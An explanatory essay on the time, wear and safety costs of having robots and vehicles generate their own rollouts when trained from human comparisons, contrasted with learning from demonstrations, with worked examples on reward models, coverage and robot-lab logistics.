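# The cost and danger of learner rollouts when robots and vehicles are trained from human comparisons

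## How machines are trained from comparisons and from demonstrations

In learning from human comparisons, people watch pairs of a machine's behaviours and say which is better, and the machine is trained on their judgements. Developers use this method where nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. It is best known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in language models, where people judge pieces of text that cost almost nothing to produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011, before it was used on language models. Its modern form comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on video games and simulated robots.

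The main alternative to learning from comparisons is learning from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task and engineers train the machine to reproduce the recording. Comparisons require examples of behavior to compare. If a robot or vehicle has to produce those examples by moving, every attempt takes time on real hardware and may break something or hurt someone. These drawbacks seem to favor demonstrations, though how much depends on what each method involves.

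### Policies, rollouts and trajectories

A robot arm folding a shirt gets images of the table from cameras and the angles of its joints from sensors. A policy is the program that maps what the machine senses to what it does next, such as closing the gripper or moving it four centimetres to the left. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, and training means changing those values. Many robot policies now start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into robot actions.

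A rollout is one run of a policy, on the real arm or in a simulator. It yields a trajectory, the recorded sequence of situations and actions from the crumpled shirt to wherever the shirt ends up. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product, which for the first few steps looks like this:

P(trajectory) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

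P(s₀) is the probability that the shirt starts out crumpled in this particular way. π is the policy, which gives the probability of selecting action a in situation s. T is the physics, which gives the probability that the action leads to the next situation. Training changes only π, but π applies at every step, so even a small change to the policy can lead to quite different trajectories, with the shirt in positions that no earlier version produced. For cloth, T is also very hard to calculate. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, point out that a garment can deform in practically unlimited ways, and that analytical models of this often need too much computation. Running a folding policy is therefore the most direct way to find out what it does.

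Data is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, and off-policy otherwise. As Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain for language models in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, a rollout is on-policy in the round of training that produced it and off-policy in every later round. Likewise, if the arm folds forty shirts on Monday and the engineers update the policy overnight, the forty recordings are off-policy on Tuesday. Recordings of a human expert are also off-policy, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field.

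Reinforcement learning algorithms, which improve a policy by trial and error against a numerical score, differ in which rollouts they can use. Some train only on fresh on-policy rollouts and then discard them. Others store old rollouts in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Kaufmann and colleagues describe training on fresh data as usually more stable and reuse as needing fewer new rollouts. Offline reinforcement learning takes reuse furthest, training on a fixed collection of recordings so that the policy does not act until training is over.

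### The comparison loop

Training from comparisons repeats three steps.

In the first, the policy controls the arm as it tries to fold a number of shirts, and cameras record the attempts. If the policy is untrained, the arm moves more or less at random, but engineers can also give the policy some skill beforehand. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) began with demonstrations of varying quality when they trained a real arm to fold a pair of shorts.

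To make a comparison, a person then watches two clips and says which shows the better behaviour. For example, the arm might tuck in both sleeves and leave a flat rectangle in one clip, but leave a sleeve hanging out in the other. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and also let people say that the two were equally good or that they could not compare them. Torne and colleagues preferred to show whole trajectories, because two short clips may come from different stages of the task, and it is hard to say whether a tidy first fold is better than a passable last one. They also found a single verdict ambiguous when one attempt was faster and the other safer, so they let people name the criteria they were using and judge the attempts on each one.

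The third step turns these judgments into a training signal. Engineers fit a reward model, a model that gives a score to behaviour, so that the behaviour people preferred tends to get the higher score. The usual link between scores and judgments is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

R(A) is the score of clip A, commonly the sum of the scores the reward model gives to each moment of the clip, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Suppose the neat fold scores 2 and the fold with the hanging sleeve scores 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the model predicts that a person will choose the neat fold with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a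 gap of three gives 95%.

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's answer. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the neat fold and 1.31 if they chose the hanging sleeve. In the second case, the adjustment raises the hanging sleeve's score relative to the neat fold's. One odd answer among several hundred does little harm. Christiano and colleagues also built in a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

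Once the reward model is fitted, its scores take the place of human comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm runs the policy, scores its actions with the reward model, and changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. This also requires rollouts. Unlike rollouts for judging, which people watch and compare, these rollouts for policy training are used to raise the score, and nobody watches most of them. Kaufmann and colleagues say one benefit of a separate reward model is that rollouts without any human label can still improve the policy.

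The improved policy then produces new clips, and the loop starts again. People's criteria change over successive rounds. Torne and colleagues report that early judgments of the shorts were about whether each fold happened at all, while later ones were about wrinkles and alignment. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, adjust the policy from the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, but they still need a better and a worse behaviour to contrast.

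### The imitation loop

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task, often by controlling the robot remotely. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as ordinary supervised learning: the designer collects expert demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy and a measure of error, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make the error small.

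In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded 200 hours of operators folding T-shirts with a remote-controlled two-armed robot. In each demonstration, the operator took a crumpled T-shirt out of a box, flattened it, folded it and put it in the corner of the table, which typically took between one and three minutes. The recordings contain three video streams (one from above and one from each wrist) and the joints' positions and actions. Each instant of a recording therefore pairs what the robot sensed with what the operator made it do.

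The policy, for which the team used an existing VLA as a starting point, then has to predict the second half of each pair from the first. The quantity to minimise is an average over all N pairs:

L = (1/N) × Σ error(π(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here oᵢ is what the robot sensed at instant i, π(oᵢ) is the action the policy gives for it, and aᵢ is the operator's action. For continuous movements, the error is usually the squared difference between the two actions. If the operator moved the gripper four centimetres to the left and the policy outputs three centimetres for the same images, the error is 1; if it outputs one centimetre, the error is 9. A computer goes through the recordings many times and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the average error. The robot does not move during this training. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making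 Tasks*, see the strength of behaviour cloning as its not needing any interaction with the environment.

Nobody judges the folds in this procedure, so the robot learns to copy whatever the operators did, including their clumsy stretches. Chen and colleagues' robot folded none of twelve initially crumpled shirts after plain behaviour cloning on all 200 hours of recordings. It folded eight of twelve when the team gave more weight to moments when the fold was visibly progressing, as estimated by a reward model.

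The survey *Physical AI* (2026) stresses that a policy with a small error on the recordings can still fail to fold a shirt, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that arise when the policy acts. The difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy's actions lead to is called distribution shift, and it can cause small mistakes to compound. One remedy is an intervention, where a person takes over from the policy during a rollout and shows what to do from there. Moletta and colleagues gathered part of their cloth-folding data this way.

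### Why anyone wants comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot perform. Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help even though the coach usually cannot match the athlete. Demonstration is especially hard for machines with many joints and a body unlike a human one, the example Christiano and colleagues give. Kaufmann and colleagues add that machines trained by inferring the goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

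Shirt folding is moderately hard to demonstrate. Almost anyone can fold a shirt by hand, but doing it well through a pair of remote-controlled grippers is harder, and Chen and colleagues observe that large collections of demonstrations often include poor recordings by less experienced operators. People also like their shirts folded differently and find it hard to describe how, so Moletta and colleagues conclude that users should show the robot what they want, though they concede that collecting demonstrations is slow and expensive. Comparing takes less skill, since the person only has to look at two folded shirts and pick one.

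### The argument for demonstrations on physical machines

The case against comparisons on robots and vehicles has six premises.

1. Comparisons need behaviour to judge. Nobody can say which of two folds is better until there are two folds to look at.

2. The learner must produce that behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, names the need to collect preference data on the output of the model in training as one of two main challenges with such data.

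3. On a physical machine this is costly. Rollouts on a real robot take up physical time, which limits how many anyone can collect, as Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, note in their survey of ways to evaluate robot behaviour. Torne and colleagues consider a standard on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, effective in simulation and for language models, where rollouts are cheap, and too wasteful of them for a real arm.

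4. It is also dangerous. A learner has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, and harm done in the course of this is called unsafe exploration. A single wrong action can be enough to damage the hardware, according to Wan and colleagues, and Levine and colleagues name autonomous driving as a field where collecting data by trial is dangerous.

5. Demonstrations avoid both burdens. A competent person controls the machine during the recording, and the fitting takes place on a computer. *LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source software library for robot learning, recommends behaviour cloning as a pragmatic alternative to reinforcement learning in the real world, partly because it reduces the risk of exploration.

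6. Simulation removes the burdens only in part. A simulator computes what would follow from an action. Engineers either build it by hand from the laws of physics or train a model on recorded data to make the prediction (a learned simulator, also called a dynamics model or world model). Its cloth may not behave like real cloth. Wan and colleagues warn that a generated rollout can end in success where the real robot would have failed.

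The conclusion is that people training a physical machine should use demonstrations rather than comparisons when demonstrations of the task are available. This argument works only if the comparisons have to be of the learner's own attempts. If people could just as well compare behaviour from another source, the cost and danger of those attempts would not count against comparisons.

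## Why comparison training uses the learner's own behaviour

People need behaviour to compare, but the learner does not have to produce it. Christiano and colleagues define a clip as a sequence of observations and actions, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate the probability that a person prefers one clip to another. The clips could be two recordings of an operator folding a shirt, or two attempts by another laboratory's robot. In offline preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare clips from a fixed collection of recordings, and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the policy that produced those recordings as unknown.

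Most comparison training still uses the learner's own behaviour. This is convenient because the reinforcement learning algorithm is already running the policy, so clips of it require no extra rollouts. It also helps because reward models go wrong on behaviour unlike what people have judged.

### How little of the behaviour people watch

Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper move forward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched ones trained on the true score. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so for each task people judged 700 × 2 × 1.5 = 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes, of rollouts.

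The rollouts for policy training took far longer. A 1.5-second clip contained 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, so the robots took 10 to 40 steps a second. The team slowed the rate of labelling as training went on, and it fell to half its starting value only after two million steps. Those steps alone amount to about 14 hours of movement at 40 steps a second, or 56 hours at 10 steps a second.

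In the paper, a full run of an Atari game lasts 50 million steps. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, each of two 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the run. At 15 steps a second, that is five hours of viewing out of 39 days of play. In a third case, the team taught the simulated hopper to do a backflip, for which it had no ready-made score. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 judgments and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of experience, simulated much faster than real time. The clips for those judgments add up to 45 minutes, around 1% of that experience.

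The reward model is meant to handle this imbalance. In some earlier methods, the machine learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, which Christiano and colleagues considered infeasible for games that need thousands of hours of experience. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) increased the imbalance by training a second model to predict some of the human answers. They report needing human feedback on less than 0.01% of the learner's interactions.

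On a physical machine, most of the burden comes from reinforcement learning rather than from the comparisons, because a robot trained on a hand-written score would also need those 14 to 56 hours. The amount of experience needed also depends heavily on the algorithm. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced Christiano and colleagues' on-policy algorithm with one that reuses old rollouts, because it needs significantly less experience on the same kind of simulated robot.

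Judging requires more footage than those 35 minutes, though. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they showed to people, and picked the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most. For 700 comparisons, that makes nearly six hours of candidate clips. The training rollouts already supplied these clips, but engineers who improved a policy without rollouts would have to produce them separately or do without the selection.

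Much of the later research tries to reduce the number of human judgments rather than the number of rollouts. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model to also predict what follows each action, using all of the policy's experience, including rollouts no person had judged. With 50 comparisons, a simulated walking robot reached 66% of the performance it achieved when trained on the true score. Without this addition, the same method reached 21% with 50 comparisons and 74% with 500. The unjudged rollouts thus replace some of the human judgments. This works well in a simulator but is less attractive on a real arm, where machine time may be scarcer than human attention, although the policies also learned faster with this method.

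### When all the comparisons come first

If 35 minutes of clips are enough, engineers might hope to collect and judge them all on the first day. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this works with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes.

In their normal procedure for the simulated robots, 175 of the 700 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. The rest were collected during training, at a decreasing rate, and used clips of the policy as it improved. In the ablation, all the comparisons were collected at the beginning. A script answered the comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher true score, so human error cannot explain the outcome. The team averaged results over five runs for each robot task and three for each game.

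Performance was poor when the reward model was fitted only to early clips. In Pong, where each player tries to get a ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. This led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Christiano and colleagues attribute the problem to changes in the situations a policy visits as it learns. A reward model fitted to early clips captures only part of the true score, and a policy that maximises this part can behave bizarrely.

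This probably happens in Pong because an untrained paddle misses most balls, so the early clips differ mainly in whether the ball got past it. Those clips can teach a reward model that missing is bad, but few of them show a well-placed winning shot, so the model has little basis for scoring a win above one more return. It would then score a policy that returns every ball forever about as highly as one that wins points.

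The normal procedure guards against this in two ways. It collects new comparisons throughout training, and in the Atari games it trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that recent behaviour had enough influence on it.

The ablation does not quite show that the learner must supply the clips, because its early clips were old and also came from a policy that could barely play. The experiment cannot separate the effects of age and poor play. Christiano and colleagues did not try a fixed set of comparisons drawn from competent play. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) has the same limitation in its test on a simulated running robot, where the recordings came from a random policy and there were too few comparisons for the results to match training on the true score.

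### How a reward model fails outside its data

Suppose people compare clips of a robot arm laying a shirt sleeve across the body of the shirt, and the gripper never moves faster than 10 centimetres a second. People prefer the faster clips because the job gets done sooner. At much higher speeds, the sleeve would whip round and drag the shirt off the table, but no clip shows this. Let the score behind people's choices be 0.4v − 0.01v², where v is the speed in centimetres a second. The score peaks at 20 centimetres a second and falls back to zero at 40. The engineers do not know this formula and have only people's answers about the slow clips, which a straight line, 0.3v, fits well.

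| Speed (cm/s) | Score behind people's choices | Reward model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 13 | 3.51 | 3.9 | +0.39 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| 30 | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| 40 | 0 | 12 | +12 |

The model predicts people's choices well for slow movements. Given clips at 10 and 5 centimetres a second, people choose the faster one 78% of the time, and the model predicts 82%. Detecting that difference would take about 400 comparisons of the pair. Given clips at 40 and 10 centimetres a second, the model predicts with near certainty that people will choose the faster one, but they would do so only 5% of the time. A neural network is flexible enough to fit a curve that turns downwards, but the slow clips give it almost no information about where the turn should be.

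Policy training then searches for the highest score and finds it at the greatest speed the motors allow. Outside its training data, a reward model can score behaviour too low or too high. The policy avoids behaviour that is scored too low, so it at most misses a good option, but optimisation leads it towards behaviour that is scored too high.

Now suppose the engineers let the policy speed up only a little, from 10 to 13 centimetres a second, and show people clips of the result. People choose the faster clip 62% of the time, but the reward model predicted 71%. Refitting the model to these choices makes its score rise less steeply with speed. After a few more rounds, the speed passes 20 centimetres a second and people start to prefer the slower clips. The refitted model then gives lower scores to higher speeds, and the policy settles near the speed people like best, without anyone having had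 to see the arm move at 40 centimetres a second. The main reason for taking clips from the current policy is that they test the reward model in the region where its scores are about to influence what the machine does.

A few clips from a region may not be enough, because people's answers are partly random and the randomness does not average out over so few. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) contains a proof that one sample of a bad option can mislead many preference-training methods, even if the data cover the good options well. In the shirt example, the sample could be a single clip at 40 centimetres a second in which the shirt happened to stay on the table. The proof also applies to several methods that try to prevent such failures by keeping the new policy close to the initial one.

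### Coverage, and the case for fresh comparisons

Coverage is how well data from one policy informs a learner about another. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely, based on how much the relevant features of behaviour vary under each policy. When there are only two options, the definition reduces to simple counting.

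Suppose the arm can move slowly or fast, the current policy moves fast 1% of the time, and the best policy would do so half the time. A comparison provides information about speed only if one clip is slow and the other fast. The chance of this is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, when both clips come from the current policy, and 50% when both come from the best policy. The coverage number is the ratio of the two chances, about 25, so engineers who draw clips from the current policy need roughly 25 times as many comparisons to learn the same amount about speed.

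If a first batch of comparisons shifts the policy so that it moves fast 10% of the time, the chance of an informative pair rises to 18% and the coverage number falls below 3. The next batch is therefore much more useful than the first, and the policy it produces supplies better pairs again. Kim and colleagues call this coverage improvement and prove that it greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. With fixed comparisons drawn from the starting policy, the number needed grows, in the worst case, like C/ε², where C is the starting coverage number and ε is the error the engineers will accept. With fresh comparisons in sufficiently large batches, it grows like C × ln(1/ε). If ε is 0.01, C is multiplied by 10,000 with fixed comparisons and by 4.6 with fresh ones, ignoring constants.

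These numbers should not be assumed to hold for robots. Kim and colleagues ran their experiments on language models and studied a setting in which each choice stands alone, like a single answer to a question. A robot's actions change the situations it faces next, which if anything makes old comparisons become outdated faster.

The same paper also weakens the case for learner rollouts. Kim and colleagues construct a mixture of examples, chosen before training for how informative they would be, and prove that a method using it converges in two rounds, however poor the starting policy's coverage. Convergence therefore depends on the spread of the data, and the learner's own behaviour is one way to get that spread. For language models the alternative is easy, because a computer can generate whatever text the mixture requires. If the mixture includes a fast sleeve movement, somebody has to make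 a robot perform it, find a recording of it or simulate it.

### Which clips are worth judging

Christiano and colleagues tried to choose clips that would teach the reward model more by picking pairs on which several models disagreed, but this made performance worse on some tasks. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers the explanation that the selected clips often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces. Judging them may improve the reward model overall without helping the policy with what it is doing now.

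Hu and colleagues first showed this with a point that has to cross a square from near one corner to the opposite one. A script compared only eight pairs of five-step clips in total, preferring the clip that stayed closer to the goal. They chose the clips at random, by disagreement between reward models, or took the most recent ones. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement typically lay in parts of the square that the current policy did not visit. With recent clips, the point learned to reach the goal faster.

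They then tested the idea on nine simulated robot tasks. On most of them, they took clips from about the last ten trajectories, while the standard method used the last hundred. With 100 comparisons, a walking robot scored 803 on average, against 389 for the standard method and 949 for training on the true score. With 600 comparisons, a four-legged running robot scored 404, against 167 for the standard method. These figures include two other changes to the method, but performance also improved considerably on the three tasks where the team changed only the choice of clips. Performance declined when they drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the policy's whole history instead. The evidence is weaker for manipulation, which is closer to folding shirts. Success at unlocking a door rose from 74% to 80%, with a standard deviation of nearly 38 percentage points between runs.

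Hu and colleagues also give a bound that makes the intuition more exact:

average error in value ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + α

Value is the total score that the policy can expect from an action onwards, with each further step's score multiplied by another factor of γ, commonly 0.99. ε is the reward model's average error per step, and α is the average error that the reinforcement learning algorithm adds when it estimates value. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in value. Both averages are over the situations that the current policy visits. The reward model's errors in other situations don't affect the bound, however large they are, but after the policy changes, ε has to be measured again on the new behaviour.

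Taking clips from recent training requires no additional rollouts. Hu and colleagues considered running the current policy just to produce clips for judging, but reused recent training rollouts to avoid the extra ones. The clips were therefore slightly off-policy, but the method still worked.

A sensible alternative to recency, used in *UBP2* (2026), is to give priority to clips that the reward model scores highly but is uncertain about. For the arm in the earlier example, these would be movements somewhat faster than those people have judged so far, which the policy is likely to try next. Like Hu and colleagues' approach, this avoids using human judgments on behaviour that the policy no longer produces.

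It may also be enough for one clip in each pair to come from the learner. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a flawed, hand-written score and corrects it using people's preferences between the behaviour it leads to and the behaviour of a separate reference policy. This took fewer comparisons than learning a score from scratch, and it worked even when the reference policy was randomly initialised. The learner's clip is harder to replace, because a mistake in the score shows up in what a policy does to exploit it.

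### Old judgments and new behaviour

Human judgments from earlier tasks can be reused to label a learner's new behaviour. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 human comparisons on each of a few simulated tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, and then trained a policy on a different task, such as opening a door, without any human judgments of that task. The policy still made rollouts of the new task. For each new pair of clips, a program found earlier pairs that differed in a similar way and copied their labels. It gave a label less weight if the new pair looked unlike anything in the earlier data, and removing this weighting made training slower, its final result worse, or both.

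The resulting policies matched or beat ones trained on labels computed from the new task's true score. When the earlier comparisons came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not compare fresh human judgments with fixed ones on the same task, so their experiment does not establish how much fresh judgments help in control. It does show that a robot can need new rollouts without needing new human labels, since the simulated robot still had to practise the new task after they eliminated its labels.

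Comparisons therefore do not require learner rollouts, but a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and training tends to move the policy away from that behaviour. Engineers can keep showing people what the policy now does, find suitable behaviour elsewhere, or keep the policy close to what people have already seen. How much new behaviour they need depends on how much the policy has to change. An arm that already folds shirts and should do it a little faster may need only a few rounds of clips, whereas the simulated hopper had to get from random twitching to a backflip.

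## What rollouts cost on a physical machine

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues wrote that a learner's interactions with its environment are often "radically cheaper" than interactions with people. For one Atari game, they estimated about $25 for computing, based on roughly a day on a rented machine, and about $36 for labelling, based on five hours at the US minimum wage. The computing was this cheap because the simulator ran much faster than real time. In real time, the 50 million steps of a full run would take 926 hours.

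A robot taking the same number of steps at the same rate would need all 926 hours. Paying an attendant the same minimum wage, $7.25 an hour, would cost about $6,700 for that time, excluding the robot itself. This is a rough extension of the 2017 figures, not one made by Christiano and colleagues, but it makes rollouts the main expense instead of comparisons. Cutting the robot's rollouts by less than 0.3% would save $18, as much as halving the number of comparisons saves in the Atari game, where the total cost is $61.

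Most robot tasks need far less than 926 hours. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ibarz, Tan and colleagues review their work with real robots at Google and find that simple skills such as opening a door or stacking Lego bricks take two to four hours of interaction. But an hour of interaction requires more than an hour of the robot's time.

### Machine time

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small arm and logged every attempt it made. Two policies already trained from demonstrations took turns, one moving a cube from the table to a tray and the other moving it back. In the first session, a successful attempt took 18 to 40 seconds, while a failed one ran to the 48-second time limit. The arm then needed about five more seconds to return to its starting pose. Five of the eleven attempts failed, and these took up 56% of the time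 a policy was controlling the arm.

If failed rollouts run to a time limit like this, a learner's first rollouts are the slowest, because its policy is still bad.

The time a robot spends moving also understates how long the work takes. In *Mulligan* (2026), a session of 200 attempts at routing a cable took about 5.2 hours but produced only 104 minutes of recorded movement. That is 94 seconds of session time per attempt, including 31 seconds of movement. Recorded time leaves out resets, object placement and the operator's pauses. Some papers report recorded time and others report total session time, so "twenty minutes of robot data" can easily mean an hour in the laboratory.

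### Putting the scene back

Before each new attempt, someone or something has to restore the starting conditions. Shirt folding is easy to reset because anyone can crumple the shirt. A bottle cap is harder. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, a robot learning to screw it on needs it unscrewed before it can try again, and for pouring or assembly the reset may be as difficult as the task.

In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators ran 2,520 rollouts of fairly simple table-top tasks, such as stacking blocks or folding a tea towel, on three low-cost robot cells. Resetting the scene and scoring the attempt took about ten seconds of active work per rollout, or about seven hours in total. The ten-second figure is an estimate made afterwards.

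Hand resets can also hurt the people who do them. Ibarz and colleagues describe two projects that stopped before reaching 1,000 trials because the people doing the resets began to feel back pain. In one, a person kept bringing back a hockey puck. In the other, a person carried a walking robot back whenever it reached the end of a five-metre workspace.

Engineers can avoid much of this work by choosing the task well. Telrandhe and Sharma's two policies reset the task for each other as long as the cube stays within reach. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot walk back and forth inside a small circle, so nobody had to carry it to a starting line.

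However, in *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without regular resets, the policy learned less from each interaction when the scene was reset less often. Part of the problem was that the arm began each task wherever the last one had left it. Moving the arm back to a standard position helped and needed no person. Telrandhe and Sharma had the same problem. Their placing policy failed five times out of five in the continuous loop until they added a return to the starting pose, because every demonstration had begun there. Returning the arm automatically therefore takes little effort and is worthwhile, but resetting the scene less often may require more rollouts.

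### Wear, breakage and materials

Reinforcement learning is hard on hardware because the robot tries varied and often jerky movements. The best long-run figures come from *ROBEL* (2019), which describes a low-cost robot hand and a four-legged walker. Over twelve months at two sites, 29 motors broke in about 14,000 hours of training, or about one every 480 hours. The count includes failures while the robots were still being developed, and the finished versions were more reliable. Vibration from repeated collisions also loosened screws.

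Breakage is a minor expense for small, repairable robots. Lupu and colleagues' robot has eight motors from the same product family and costs about $2,200 in parts, so a motor costs at most $275 on average. Replacing one motor every 480 hours would cost roughly 57 cents an hour, less than a tenth of the minimum wage.

Hardware damage still interrupts training. While developing their robot, Lupu and colleagues dealt with worn foot tips, cracked leg housings and a fractured hip cover. One leg broke during a learning run, and they repaired it within ten minutes and carried on. They also shortened the initial phase of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000, or about four minutes, partly to spare the hardware. A light humanoid can be just as robust. The robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) fell 38 times, on surfaces including concrete, with only two failures, caused by loose screws and glue.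 It was usually back in operation within three to five seconds.

Larger machines have failed more often. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) quotes a team from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a 2015 competition for disaster-response robots, as saying that its Atlas humanoid had a mean time between failures of "hours or, at most, days".

Wear also makes old rollouts less useful for training, because the robot no longer behaves quite as it did when they were recorded. Ibarz and colleagues found that one grasping policy lost 5% of its performance within 800 grasps as the gripper's fingers wore down. A walking policy can stop working after a few weeks because the robot has changed so much.

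Some tasks use up materials too. A robot learning to cut vegetables needs a new vegetable for every attempt, and a weld between two pieces of metal cannot be undone. Objects that look reusable also wear out. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, an eye-drops carton and the velcro on a cable deteriorated during the evaluation, which may have changed how difficult those tasks were. The material cost depends almost entirely on the task, from nothing for a shirt to a good deal for a machined part.

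### The person standing by

A robot learning by trial and error usually has a person next to it who stops it when something is about to go wrong and restarts it afterwards. Ibarz and colleagues say that most robot-learning experiments up to 2021 had one operator closely watching one robot.

A robot still needs supervision as it improves. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator supervised every training run and took over when failure was close but still avoidable. The operator controlled the robot for 15–20% of the steps early in training and for 0–3% near the end, but was present throughout, so the cost of wages did not fall with the number of interventions. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this constant vigilance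 is tiring and expensive, which limits how long and how widely people can train robots.

A robot could instead call for help only when it needs it, but a good rule for this is hard to find. Telrandhe and Sharma tested a rule that stopped the arm and called a person after two failures in a row. Compared with letting the arm try again, the rule doubled the number of calls per success and saved no robot time. An attempt right after a failure was about as likely to succeed as any other. The test covered only five sessions with one arm, so the result may not hold for robots that get stuck more often.

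### Why on-policy algorithms suffer most

On-policy algorithms compute each update by estimating how the score would change if the current policy's actions became slightly more or less likely. This estimate requires rollouts from the current policy, so after each update the algorithm cannot reuse the old rollouts and the robot has to move again.

Suppose training takes 100 updates and each one uses 40 attempts at folding a shirt. An on-policy learner has to make 4,000 attempts, which would take 104 hours at the 94 seconds per attempt of the cable-routing session. If a replay buffer lets the learner use each attempt in ten updates, it needs only 400 attempts, or about ten hours. Ibarz and colleagues report that standard on-policy algorithms need roughly ten times as much data as off-policy ones. Careful tuning can reduce this to two or three times as much on some tasks, and they think the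 extra data is sometimes worth collecting because on-policy algorithms are more stable and easier to use.

Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms in 2017 because these work well with a reward model that keeps changing. The additional rollouts that such algorithms need were easy to run in a simulator.

*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2026) calls on-policy training impractical on real robots because it needs many parallel rollouts and repeated resets. In simulated manipulation tasks, it started with a VLA fine-tuned on a single demonstration per task and allowed 2,500 rollouts for each group of ten tasks. On-policy training raised the average success rate only from 40.5% to 44.6%. On a real arm at the cable-routing pace, 2,500 rollouts would take 65 hours. Off-policy training can take much less robot time. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung et al., 2026) needed an average of 19 minutes of robot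 data per task, with a pretrained VLA and an operator ready to intervene.

On-policy learning can be practical on a physical robot when the problem is small. Lupu and colleagues' robot learned to walk in about an hour with SARSA(λ), a simple on-policy algorithm, in all five trials, though it moved at only two to four centimetres a second. The team first made the problem much easier by designing the leg movements by hand, so that the algorithm only had to choose one of eight every half second. They also tried 100 settings of the algorithm in simulation, ten times each, to find one that worked well. Learning on the robot was practical partly because much of the search had already been done elsewhere.

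### Seven arms and 580,000 grasps

Reusing data matters even more when a robot has to handle many different objects. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained robot arms to pick unfamiliar objects out of a bin. It ruled out on-policy algorithms because the arms would have had to practise on a wide range of objects again after every update. Its off-policy algorithm instead learned from all the arms' past attempts, including those by a crude hand-written policy that succeeded 15–30% of the time.

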